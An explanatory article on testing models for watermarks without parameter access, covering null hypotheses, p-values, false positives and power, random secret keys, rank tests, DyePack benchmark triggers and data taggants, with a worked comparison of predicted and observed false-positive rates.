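# Testing a model for a watermark without access to its parameters: null hypotheses, false positives and power

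## What is a watermark test on a model that cannot be inspected?

In machine learning, a watermark is a statistical pattern that someone deliberately puts into a model or its training data. A secret key, which the owner chooses at random, determines which of many possible patterns is the watermark. Anyone with the key can look for the pattern later, but other people should not notice it.

A model's owner can use a watermark when it suspects that a rival copied the model or trained a new one on its outputs. If the rival will not share its model's parameters, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, the owner can only send it questions and study the answers. A watermark test is a procedure for deciding from those answers whether to declare that the watermark is present, with a known limit on how often it will wrongly flag an unrelated model.

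A watermark test usually has to convince someone other than the owner and the holder of the suspect model, such as a court, an arbitrator or the public. This judge has no reason to trust the owner, who gains from a positive result, so the test must produce a number that means the same thing whoever computes it. The tester may be the owner or an outsider. In *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of models trained on another model's outputs, the tester is either the owner or a third party authorised by the owner. The tester chooses all the questions but never sees the suspect model's training data.

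### Testing a model and testing a text

Most watermark detectors take a passage of text and estimate how likely it is that a particular model helped produce it. The test in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) takes a whole model as its input instead.

A passage has a fixed length, which limits the evidence it can provide. A model can keep producing text for as long as the tester pays for it, in reply to prompts that the tester picks. The extra text is useful because the signal is much fainter. Text straight from a watermarked model carries the watermark throughout, whereas a second model that has learned from such text, mixed with a great deal of other text, retains only a trace. Sander and colleagues found that running the ordinary text detector on the second model's output was ineffective, and instead scored up to millions of tokens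 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The false alarm rate of a model test is also harder to measure than that of a text test. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a watermark for language models, measured its text detector's false alarms on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. Nobody can collect a million independently trained language models, so confidence in a model test has to come mostly from other sources.

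What the tester can do depends on how much access the holder of the suspect model gives. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's final output, such as the label "horse" from an image classifier or text from a language model. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one, and with grey-box access the tester also sees some or all of these probabilities, or the scores used to compute them. A tester who has the parameters can run the model privately and look for traces of the watermark in its weights.

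Sander and colleagues distinguish only "open" and "closed" access. Their open test does not strictly need the parameters, only the model's next-token scores at every position of a text that the tester supplies. In practice, testers can mostly get these scores only from a model whose holder has published it.

The tester's knowledge of the training data varies too. Sander and colleagues call a test supervised if the owner of the watermarked model has kept all the text it generated for the holder of the suspect model, and unsupervised if the holder used accounts that can't be traced back to them. They regard the unsupervised case as the most realistic.

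### Three situations, and two kinds of mark

In the simplest case, the owner watermarks a model and someone else copies it. The copier may then alter the copy, by training it a little further on new data or by compressing it so that it needs less computation, and the owner wants to know whether the altered model descends from the watermarked one. The watermark in this case is usually a set of triggers, inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in a chosen way.

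The owner of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal can watermark it by making a hundred pictures of coloured noise, drawing one of the ten labels at random for each, and training the model to give those labels as well as to classify animals. The pictures and their labels are the key. An unmarked classifier's answers are unrelated to the drawn labels, so it will match about ten of them, while a straight copy will match nearly all. An altered copy falls in between. The tester needs only the labels the model outputs, so black-box access is enough.

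Triggers require the owner to have once had control of the suspect model or an ancestor of it. Chang and colleagues stress that their case is different because the owner never trained the suspect. In this second situation, the mark is in data that the suspect's holder used for training. Sander and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier work on images, call marked data "radioactive" if training on it leaves a detectable trace.

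The data may be a collection that its owner reworded before publishing. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), the marked version of an exam-style question about a broken thermometer adds the words "activity" and "responsible" and drops "experiment" and "safety". The data may instead be the outputs of a marked model. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is known as distillation. These outputs can be scores rather than prose. In the experiments in *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students picked up a mark from the teacher's scores of their answers alone.

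For text, the easiest watermark to follow is the green list, a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that Sander and colleagues used in their main experiments. Before the model picks each token, a program feeds the secret key and the two preceding tokens to a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. The program uses that number to select a quarter of the vocabulary as the green list for that position. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, and the model picks as usual, now with a higher chance of choosing a green token. At the next position the two preceding tokens are different, so the list changes too, and no word is favoured throughout the text.

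To test a passage, the key's holder rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the tokens that fall on it. In unmarked text, about a quarter of the tokens should be green, or about 50 in 200. A count of 80 or more would occur by chance in roughly two in a million unmarked passages of that length, provided the text is not repetitive.

This also explains why a student model trained on watermarked text shows only a weak trace of the watermark. The green list after one pair of tokens cannot be predicted from the list after another pair, so the student can learn to favor green tokens only after pairs that appeared in the watermarked text. If a tester prompts the student on unrelated topics, the count of green tokens will mostly reflect chance.

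In the third situation, someone without a key, perhaps a researcher or a customer, wants to know whether a model is watermarked at all. They have no particular pattern to count, so they have to look for the kinds of irregularities that any watermark of a given type would cause.

### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose a model's owner writes twenty questions, each with two equally good answers, and tosses a coin for each question to choose which answer the model will learn to give. Later the owner puts the same questions to a suspect model, and fifteen of its twenty answers match the ones chosen by the coin tosses.

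The null hypothesis is the statement that the tester tries to reject. Here it is roughly that the suspect has nothing to do with the coin tosses, though the exact wording matters a good deal in real tests. If it is true, each answer agrees with probability one half, and the tester should expect about ten agreements out of twenty. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For fifteen agreements, it is the probability of fifteen or more, which is 0.021.

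The tester should choose a significance level, α, before looking at the result, and declare a mark if the p-value is at or below α. With α = 0.05 the tester needs fifteen agreements, since fourteen would give a p-value of 0.058. The false-positive rate is the probability of declaring a mark when the null hypothesis holds. Here it is 2.1 percent, below the permitted 5 percent, because the number of agreements must be whole. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), which presents a watermarking method for language models, gives the general requirement that, for every α and every case the null hypothesis covers, the probability of a p-value at or below α must be no more than α. A procedure that meets this requirement for one unmarked model but not for another does not produce p-values in this sense.

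Power is the probability of declaring a mark when there is one. If a copied model still gives the taught answer 80 percent of the time, it will reach fifteen agreements in about 80 percent of tests. If further training has lowered that rate to 60 percent, the power is only 13 percent, and the test would miss most such copies. Asking 200 questions at the same α would raise the power for these copies to about 86 percent.

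The calculation of a p-value assumes that the suspect model is unmarked, so the p-value is not the probability that the model is unmarked, although people very often read it that way. Suppose an owner runs the twenty-question test on 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies that still give the taught answer 80 percent of the time. The owner will flag about 8 of the copies and about 20 of the 990 unmarked models. Roughly seven in ten of the flagged models are therefore unmarked, even though every one of them had a p-value of 0.021 or less.

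Block and colleagues define the p-value correctly, then add that smaller values make the null hypothesis less likely. That is fair as a rule of thumb, but the probability of the null hypothesis after the test depends on the test's power and on how plausible the accusation was beforehand, and the p-value includes neither.

A judge can reasonably ask for a much smaller α. At one in 100,000, a survey of the same 990 unmarked models would have about a 1 percent chance of producing a false accusation. Sander and colleagues met this threshold, with p-values below 10⁻⁵, when marked text made up only 5 percent of the suspect model's fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), though they had access to the suspect's token scores.

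### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, few companies watermarked their models' text. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of AI developers, *Indicator Watermarking*, Google's Gemini had a text watermark, OpenAI had developed one but not deployed it, and the institute found none for Anthropic's Claude.

The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and a Code of Practice sets out how. The Code is voluntary, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), but Anthropic and Google signed it in July. OpenAI also supports the Code and says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that its measures for text are still in preparation.

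Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, and Anthropic's announcement of 14 August, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), confirms this. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models as far back as Claude Opus 3, but says that text from six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if the user changes the sampling settings.

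Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, and does not use green lists. When several words would do equally well, a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic's scheme derives that number from the key and the few preceding words, so the choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match the numbers it produces. Anthropic currently offers detection only in a private preview, to some business customers and to groups such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains why the laboratories keep their keys and detectors closed.

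Anthropic says the watermark is there to comply with EU law and does not mention distillation. But a watermark in text is interesting as evidence about models because of distillation, which Chang and colleagues call a major threat to models that reason step by step.

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation that accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. A month later, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had reduced the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

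Anthropic traced the campaigns it described in February through IP addresses, request metadata and similar clues. This evidence is about who sent the requests, and it gets weaker when the collectors spread them over many accounts and resellers. A watermark test examines the finished model instead. It cannot be applied to those campaigns because Claude's text had no announced watermark at the time.

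Later campaigns may also be harder to test for if they target coding. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing, because exact work leaves fewer free choices. It describes coding as a target shared by all three campaigns, although it lists coding for Moonshot and MiniMax and reasoning for DeepSeek. Reasoning may be easier to test. Chang and colleagues detected student models that had learned mathematical reasoning from a teacher with a SynthID watermark, but that teacher had written every training example.

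## What does the null hypothesis of no mark say?

In the twenty-question test, the null hypothesis was roughly that the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's coin tosses. Researchers have made this idea precise in three ways. A tester who computes a p-value for one version but draws a conclusion about another may accuse a model that has no mark.

The historical null is that nobody derived the suspect from the marked model or trained it on marked data. This is the version that the owner and the judge care about. The independence null is that the suspect's outputs carry no information about the key, so someone who read all of them could guess the key no better than before. The distributional null is only that the test score follows a specified probability distribution. For a green-list watermark, it would be that the number of green tokens among N scored tokens is binomial, as if each token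 independently had a one-in-four chance of being green.

Papers use the name "null hypothesis" for all three. Sander and colleagues use the distributional null and prove that it includes the historical null under certain conditions. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, where the key is a random set of word pairs, uses the independence null.

### From a model's history to a test score

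If the owner draws the key at random and keeps it secret, the historical null implies that the suspect model is independent of the key. The key affects only the marked model, the marked data and whatever people make from them, so a suspect with no link to any of these would have turned out the same with a different key.

Randomness matters because people and models respond to some of the same features. If the owner of the animal classifier had labelled each noise picture with the animal it most resembled, instead of drawing the label at random, an unmarked classifier might have matched many more than ten labels in a hundred. Secrecy matters because a leaked key can end up in other models' training data. If the owner posts the pictures and labels online, someone may scrape them and train a classifier on them without using the marked model.

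Even if the key is random and secret, the tester's questions can make the answers depend on it. In Sander and colleagues' black-box test, the tester asks the suspect model watermarked questions, and a model that repeats part of a question also repeats its green tokens. When they ran the test on a model with no watermarked training data and counted these repetitions, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. It rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for an unmarked model, when they excluded tokens that followed a pair of tokens from the question. The test in *Dataset Watermarking* avoids this problem because the tester always sends the same one-line request, whatever the key.

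Independence between a model's output and the key does not by itself determine the distribution of the green-token count. Imagine an unmarked model that answers every prompt by repeating the single token "ha". Every scored position has the same two preceding tokens, and therefore the same green list, so the 200 scored tokens are all green for a quarter of the keys and none are green for the rest. The output is independent of the key, but the count is far from binomial. A binomial count would reach 80 or more with a probability of about two in a million, whereas this model's count does so with a probability of one in four. Sander and colleagues rule out such cases by scoring each combination of tokens only once. The twenty-question test avoids the problem because each question has its own coin toss.

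The random choice can also supply the null distribution directly, and it need not involve a watermark. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether one language model descends from another by using the order of the training data as the key. Developers usually shuffle their data, and the finished model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to examples from later in training. The owner obtains the suspect model's probability for each of a sample of training examples and measures how well these probabilities correlate with the examples' positions in the shuffled order. If the suspect is independent of the owner's training run, every order was equally likely, and this determines the distribution of the correlation. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the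 open models Pythia and OLMo that were tested.

A small p-value is direct evidence only against the distributional null, which the tester used to calculate it. To draw a conclusion about the suspect's history, the tester also needs two other claims to hold. The first is that if the suspect had no link to the marked model or data, its outputs would be independent of the key. The second is that if the outputs were independent of the key, the score would follow the stated distribution. If either claim is false, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ may reflect only a repetitive model or a carelessly chosen prompt.

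### A comparison with a model that does not exist

Testers without a random key must address the historical null directly. They usually use membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, generally by checking whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can give a credible false-positive rate for such a test on large commercial models.

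They start with what "not trained on this text" means, which is less clear than it looks. It could cover every conceivable training set without the text, including absurdly large ones, or sets that contain a near-copy. To settle the matter they imagine two worlds. The developer has collected a dataset D that includes the text x, and tosses a fair coin. On one side of the coin, the developer removes x, which leaves the dataset D₀. On the other side, x stays in. The developer then trains the model f. The null hypothesis is that f comes from the world without x. If the test declares x a member whenever its score T falls in a chosen range S, the false-positive rate is

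Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], with f drawn from Train(D₀).

Train(D₀) is a distribution over models because parts of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, are random. The false positive rate could be estimated by training on D₀ many times and counting how many of the resulting models the test wrongly flags. Whether the coin is fair doesn't affect the result, which concerns only the world without x. The coin makes both worlds plausible. In practice, x might be absent because a web crawler missed the page or a copyright filter removed it.

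Nobody outside the company can do this for a model like ChatGPT. Outsiders don't know the rest of D or the training procedure, and even if they did, they would have to pay to train a very large model many times. Anyone trying to measure the false-positive rate of a watermark test by retraining the suspect model without the marked data faces the same obstacles.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came unusually close to obtaining the counterfactual models that Zhang and colleagues' formula calls for. They worked with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data, their order and the intermediate versions of the model. They repeated one stage of its training, on 50 billion tokens, and inserted 7,814 documents, each chosen by coin toss from a pair of similar documents. The institute's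 own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as the counterfactual. Repeating the previous stage, on 4 trillion tokens, was beyond their budget. So even for a model with a billion parameters and public data, they obtained only one counterfactual model, for one stage of training, and the formula calls for many.

An approximate counterfactual may still be useful. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs of documents for 80 percent power at a significance level of 0.05 with the exact counterfactual, and 14 with another of the institute's models, trained on the same data in a different order. But an outsider would need the developer's recipe and data to produce such a model, and commercial developers withhold both.

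### When other texts stand in for other models

Because testers cannot retrain the model, many run the test on the same model with other texts that they know were not in its training data. If the test flags 1 percent of those texts, they report a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues use a small invented example to show how wrong this estimate can be.

The example uses the loss, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. Suppose that, by chance in training, half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x and the other half have a loss of 1. On every other text outside the training data, every model has a loss of 1. The test declares x a member if the loss is below 0.5. Its false-positive rate is 1/2, since it wrongly flags half of the models trained without x. A tester who tries it on other texts outside the training data, even a million of them,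 will find a loss of 1 every time and report a rate of 0. Zhang and colleagues call a model that behaves oddly on x alone a "bad" model. The tester has only one model, so cannot measure how much the loss on x varies between training runs.

Real losses vary more smoothly than this. A more common problem in practice is that the comparison texts differ from x in other ways. Testers often compare x with texts published after the developer stopped collecting data. An article from 2023 mentions people and events that no article from 2016 mentions, so a model may well give the two different probabilities even if neither was in its training data. Some researchers therefore compare texts from just before and just after the cut-off date. That limits the test to recent texts, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have scraped a given source long before the official cut-off.

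Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for detecting training data in 335 cases where they knew the right answer, and the methods were right in 201. One method compares the suspected texts with similar texts that were not in the training data, and declares a detection if the p-value is below 0.1. It wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 in the study as having trained on the practice questions of two standard benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, when the comparison texts were the same benchmarks' test questions. Zarzecki and colleagues say this probably happened because the practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

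Testing more texts does not remove this kind of error. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had not inserted with posts from Stack Exchange, their test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9 percent of trials. The model had trained on other arXiv papers, and this alone had raised the log-probability of the 13 absent papers by an average of 0.0421 per token. Inserting a paper added a further 0.0232. A comparison between papers and forum posts therefore mostly measures whether the model has trained on papers of that kind.

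Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model only on openly licensed material such as Wikipedia, with every excerpt of the books removed. The model will still give the published text a higher probability than the same text with Leo Osborne in it, because the remaining pages contain so much about Harry Potter. To measure the false-positive rate properly, one would have to rewrite the web for each name on the list and retrain the model every time.

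The books were not in the training data, yet the model's outputs depend on the random choice of name because that choice did not stay secret. Whether the historical null is true here depends on its wording. Word-for-word copies raise the same difficulty. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models, found passages that the models could complete exactly, deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the data of every such passage they looked up. When they deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models still completed about 1 percent, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

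Zhang and colleagues accept long word-for-word output as proof that a model trained on a text. After Liu and colleagues' experiment, such output looks more like proof that the text, or something very close to it, was in the data. A watermark test needs similar care, so its historical null should be that no influence from the marked model or data reached the suspect by any route, not merely that the holder's training files contained no marked document.

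### Models, queries and keys

A false-positive rate is an average, and the disagreements above are largely about what to average over. Zhang and colleagues' formula keeps the text fixed and averages over models trained differently. Testers who use other texts for comparison keep the model fixed and average over queries. In the "bad" model example, the average over models is 1/2 and the average over queries is 0.

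If the key is random, the tester can instead average over all the keys the owner might have drawn, keeping the suspect and its outputs fixed. *Dataset Watermarking* proves that, for any fixed collection of outputs, at most a share α of the possible keys would give a p-value of α or less. The proof assumes nothing about how the suspect was built or trained, and the tester does not have to train any models to use it.

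Averaging over keys also controls the false-positive rate for the "bad" model. Suppose the owner had picked x at random from 1,000 candidate texts, and the test flagged a model only if x had the lowest loss of them all, with ties broken at random. The owner would have had a one in 1,000 chance of picking the text with the lowest loss, so the false-positive rate would be exactly one in 1,000.

This average over keys can mislead, because an owner draws one key and may then use it on many models. Unmarked models that learned from much the same web pages tend to give similar answers, so a key that wrongly flags one of them may wrongly flag the others too. In the extreme case, with α = 0.05, one key in twenty would flag every unmarked model and the other nineteen would flag none, yet the average would still be 5 percent. A judge could reasonably ask the owner to try the same key on several models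 unconnected with the dispute.

### What a rejection shows

If the conditions hold and the p-value is small enough, the judge can conclude that the suspect's outputs depend on the key, and therefore that some route connects the two. The test does not identify the route. The suspect may be an altered copy of the marked model, or a student that its holder deliberately trained on the marked model's outputs. The holder may also have unknowingly trained the suspect on marked text from third parties. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who used ChatGPT for tasks they were supposed to do themselves, so a company could pay for human answers and train on a machine's instead. Ordinary web pages also contain some marked text now that Google and Anthropic mark their models' outputs.

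The type of mark can narrow the possible explanations. If a classifier gives the taught labels for a hundred noise pictures that the owner never published, it probably descends in some way from the marked model. A text watermark, by contrast, is in everything the marked model writes, wherever that text ends up. Sander and colleagues say their test can show that someone trained on a marked model's outputs, but may not be able to show use of the model itself.

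The owner needs other evidence, such as account records, to establish the route. A general resemblance between the two models is weak evidence, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

The suspect model's answers and the key can also be dependent because the owner chose the key to fit the answers. An owner who did this would get a tiny p-value from an unmarked model. The owner therefore has to prove separately when and how the key was drawn, because the test result doesn't show this.

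The size of the p-value does not measure how much the suspect took from the marked model. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and the p-values became extremely small because the testers scored so many examples. One test unexpectedly gave strong evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version of its dataset with duplicates, although according to its documentation the developers used the version without them. A mix-up of files would be enough to explain this, and the p-value does not show whether anyone intended it.

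## How does a random secret key bound false positives?

A random key bounds the false-positive rate because the tester can treat an unmarked suspect model as fixed, in effect a table with an answer for every possible question. Only the key is random, and the owner knows how likely each key was because they drew it.

The owner drew the label of each noise picture at random from the animal classifier's ten labels. If an unmarked classifier outputs "horse" for one of these pictures, the chance that the picture's label is also "horse" is therefore one in ten. The chance is the same whatever causes the classifier to output "horse", even if it does so for every noise picture.

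### The rank lemma

The example with 1,000 candidate texts is a special case of a rank test that Zhang and colleagues analyse. The owner draws x uniformly at random from a set X of candidates and puts only x into the marked data. Later the tester sorts the candidates from the lowest loss to the highest and declares a mark if the rank of x is k or lower. In the example, k was 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that

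false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of candidates.

To see why, fix any unmarked model f. Its losses on the candidates are now plain numbers, so the ranking is fixed too, and at most k candidates have a rank of k or lower. The owner gave every candidate the same chance, and f does not depend on the outcome, so x is one of those k candidates with probability at most k/|X|. This holds for every unmarked f, and so it also holds on average over all the models that the developer might have trained:

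Pr[rank of x ≤ k] = average over f of Pr[rank of x ≤ k, given f] ≤ k / |X|.

The unknown training data and procedure affect only which models f are likely. For each f, the false positive probability is at most k/|X|, so the average is also at most k/|X|, however the developer's choices weight the models.

The step about "at most k candidates" depends on how the tester handles ties. If a model had the same loss on every candidate and all of them shared rank 1, the test would flag the model whichever candidate the owner had drawn. To prevent this, the tester must either give tied candidates the worst rank in their group or break ties at random.

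Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to each article. If the real number has rank r by loss among the billion possible numbers, the p-value is r divided by a billion, so a rank in the lowest thousand gives a p-value of at most one in a million. At a significance level of 1 percent, a rank in the lowest ten million is enough. The tester needs grey-box access to compute the losses, and can estimate the rank from a random sample of the unused numbers instead of testing them all.

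The number also must not appear in other people's writing, where Harry Potter's name often appears. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a string of random characters in a web page's code, where a crawler will collect it but hardly any readers will notice it. The string contains no information that anyone would want to repeat.

The proof does not require the loss to be a good score. A tester who ranked the candidates by a useless score would miss real marks but would not flag more unmarked models, provided that the choice of score did not depend on which candidate was the real one. Because the proof averages over keys, an individual key can still have a false-positive rate above α. *AutoMark* (2026), a study of watermark design for language models, calls such a key "bad".

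### Triggers with randomly drawn answers

Ranking requires scores, but a tester with black-box access can get the same kind of guarantee from triggers if the owner draws the answer to each one at random. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to protect benchmarks, the public sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. A model trained on the questions gets an inflated score. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its score on those questions rose from 16.1 to 47.5 percent.

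The benchmark's maintainer chooses B trigger phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and divides the possible answers into K classes. For multiple-choice questions with ten options, the classes are the options and K is 10. The maintainer independently draws one class at random for each phrase. The published benchmark includes some questions that end with the phrase and list the drawn option as correct, whether or not it is. A model that trains on the benchmark tends to learn to choose that option whenever the phrase appears.

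For each of the B phrases, the maintainer asks the suspect model the questions that contain the phrase and notes which class it chooses most often. If that is the class drawn for the phrase, the phrase counts as a match. The test score is the number of matches.

For an unmarked model, the number of matches follows the binomial distribution with B trials and success probability 1/K. The proof again fixes the model. Its majority answers to the B phrases are then constants, m₁ to m_B. Phrase i matches if the class drawn for it happens to be mᵢ, which has probability 1/K whatever mᵢ is. The maintainer made the draws independently, so the matches are independent too. The probability of at least t matches is therefore

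the sum, for i from t to B, of C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ,

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. With eight phrases and ten classes, the probability of seven or more matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about seven in ten million. If the model chooses its answers partly at random, the tester can treat the recorded answers as fixed instead of the model, and the proof is otherwise the same.

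The maintainer publishes the drawn answers with the benchmark, so they do not stay secret. The proof requires only that they have not influenced the suspect model, so a model trained on someone else's copy of the questions does not count as unmarked.

### Why a biased model does no harm

The proof relies on the independence of the maintainer's draws, so the model's answers may depend on one another in any way. Suppose an unmarked model defaults to option C, and its majority answer to all eight phrases is therefore C. Its number of matches is the number of phrases the maintainer assigned to C, which is binomial.

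If the maintainer had instead made a single draw and used the same option for all eight phrases, the model would match all eight with probability one in ten, and otherwise none. If the maintainer had chosen C without a draw, the model would be certain to match all eight.

A test with only one phrase has the same weakness. Whatever an unmarked model's majority answer is, the randomly drawn answer matches it one time in ten, so the false-positive rate is 10 percent. Using the phrase in more questions does not lower this rate. In a demonstration, Cheng and colleagues put one phrase into a tenth of the questions. After training on them, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the drawn answer to 97.5 percent of these questions, up from 9.2 percent. But an unmarked model with a strong preference for one option could also choose it 97.5 percent of the time, and there would be a one in ten chance that this was the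 option drawn.

The number of independent draws therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. With B phrases and K classes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/Kᴮ, which is one in 100 million for eight phrases and ten classes.

### DyePack in practice

Cheng and colleagues tested five open language models on three datasets: MMLU-Pro with ten classes, Big-Bench-Hard with seven, and Alpaca, which consists of open-ended requests. For Alpaca they defined ten classes by how a reply begins. Nine are fixed openings such as "I love questions like this!", and the tenth is any other opening. The table gives the number of matches out of eight before and after one pass of training on the dataset containing the triggers.

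| Model | MMLU-Pro, before / after | Big-Bench-Hard, before / after | Alpaca, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 / 8 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 7 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 / 8 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 / 8 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 |

Cheng and colleagues tried eight phrases and smaller numbers of phrases, and no untrained model had more than one match in any of these tests. With a single phrase, however, Qwen and Mistral both matched on MMLU-Pro before any training, so a one-phrase test would have wrongly flagged two of the five models.

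The counts for untrained models are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. On Alpaca, an ordinary model's replies will nearly always fall into the tenth class. The five models probably faced the same eight draws. If so, their five zeros show little more than that none of those draws landed on the tenth class, and there was a 43 percent chance of that happening. The guarantee comes from the proof, and fifteen results are too few to establish a rate of seven in ten million.

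After training, Llama-2 had only four matches on Alpaca. The probability of four or more matches by chance is 0.5 percent. Cheng and colleagues' table lists 5.02 percent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

Cheng and colleagues report that eight phrases detected every trained model on MMLU-Pro at a false-positive rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. That rate is for a threshold of seven matches, the lowest count among the trained models. A maintainer has to choose the threshold before seeing any counts. With eight phrases and ten classes, α = 0.001 requires five matches, and α = 0.00001 requires seven.

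The choice of α mattered in a harder experiment, where Cheng and colleagues mixed about 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard and tested only for the MMLU-Pro triggers. The five models had 6, 7, 8, 8 and 5 matches. All five reached the threshold for α = 0.001, but only three reached the threshold for α = 0.00001.

More phrases make smaller p-values possible, but each phrase then appears in fewer questions, so the model may not learn it. In tests on subsets of MMLU-Pro, the best number of phrases generally rose with the size of the subset.

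### What the owner may do after the draw

The binomial calculation assumes that the owner uses every answer as drawn. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) departs from this slightly. Its key is a set of random-pixel pictures, each with a label drawn at random from the 1,000 classes in the image collection ImageNet. The method subtly alters a small share of the real photographs in a dataset, so that a classifier trained on it tends to put the drawn label among its ten likeliest answers for the random picture. An unmarked classifier does so with probability 10/1,000, or 1 percent, for each picture. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) uses the same calculation for sound recordings.

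In the experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 labelled pictures and kept the 10 whose alterations seemed to work best on their own model. Because this choice depended on the labels, they could no longer treat the remaining labels as a fair draw. Some labels may have been easier for their model because the pictures already looked a little like members of the class, and an unmarked classifier might assign those labels too.

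The tester can correct for this by counting as if all 20 pictures were still in the test. The number of matches among the 10 remaining pictures cannot exceed the number among all 20, so a binomial distribution with 20 trials gives a safe bound. Nine matches would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ with 10 trials and 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ with 20. In the main experiment, with 0.1 percent of the photographs altered, trained classifiers matched 87.5 percent of the ten pictures on average. The correction hardly matters for a mark this strong, but it could matter a good deal for a faint one.

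*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on trigger watermarks, has the owner publish a commitment to the key in advance so that they can't choose the key to fit a rival's answers. For example, the owner can hash the key together with some random characters and post the result with a date. When the owner later reveals the key, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a different key would not give the same result. The commitment proves that the key existed by that date, but not that the labels were drawn fairly.

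### A check with fresh keys

In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) compared the binomial prediction with the results of many trials. A hyperdimensional classifier converts each input into a vector of thousands of numbers and compares that vector with one stored vector per class.

Poursiami and colleagues gave each classifier 50 triggers with randomly drawn labels. They calculated the smallest number of matches whose probability under the binomial distribution is below α. Then, for each of four datasets, they ran 36,000 trials on models that were either unmarked or marked with a different key from the one being tested.

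| Dataset (number of classes) | α | Matches needed out of 50 | Predicted false positives | Observed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (10) | 1% | 11 | 0.935% | 0.925% |
| | 0.1% | 14 | 0.029% | 0.014% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing (10) | 1% | 11 | 0.935% | 0.966% |
| | 0.1% | 14 | 0.029% | 0.042% |
| ISOLET, spoken letters (26) | 1% | 7 | 0.291% | 0.281% |
| | 0.1% | 8 | 0.061% | 0.067% |
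| UCI-HAR, phone motion sensors (6) | 1% | 16 | 0.573% | 0.547% |
| | 0.1% | 18 | 0.077% | 0.056% |

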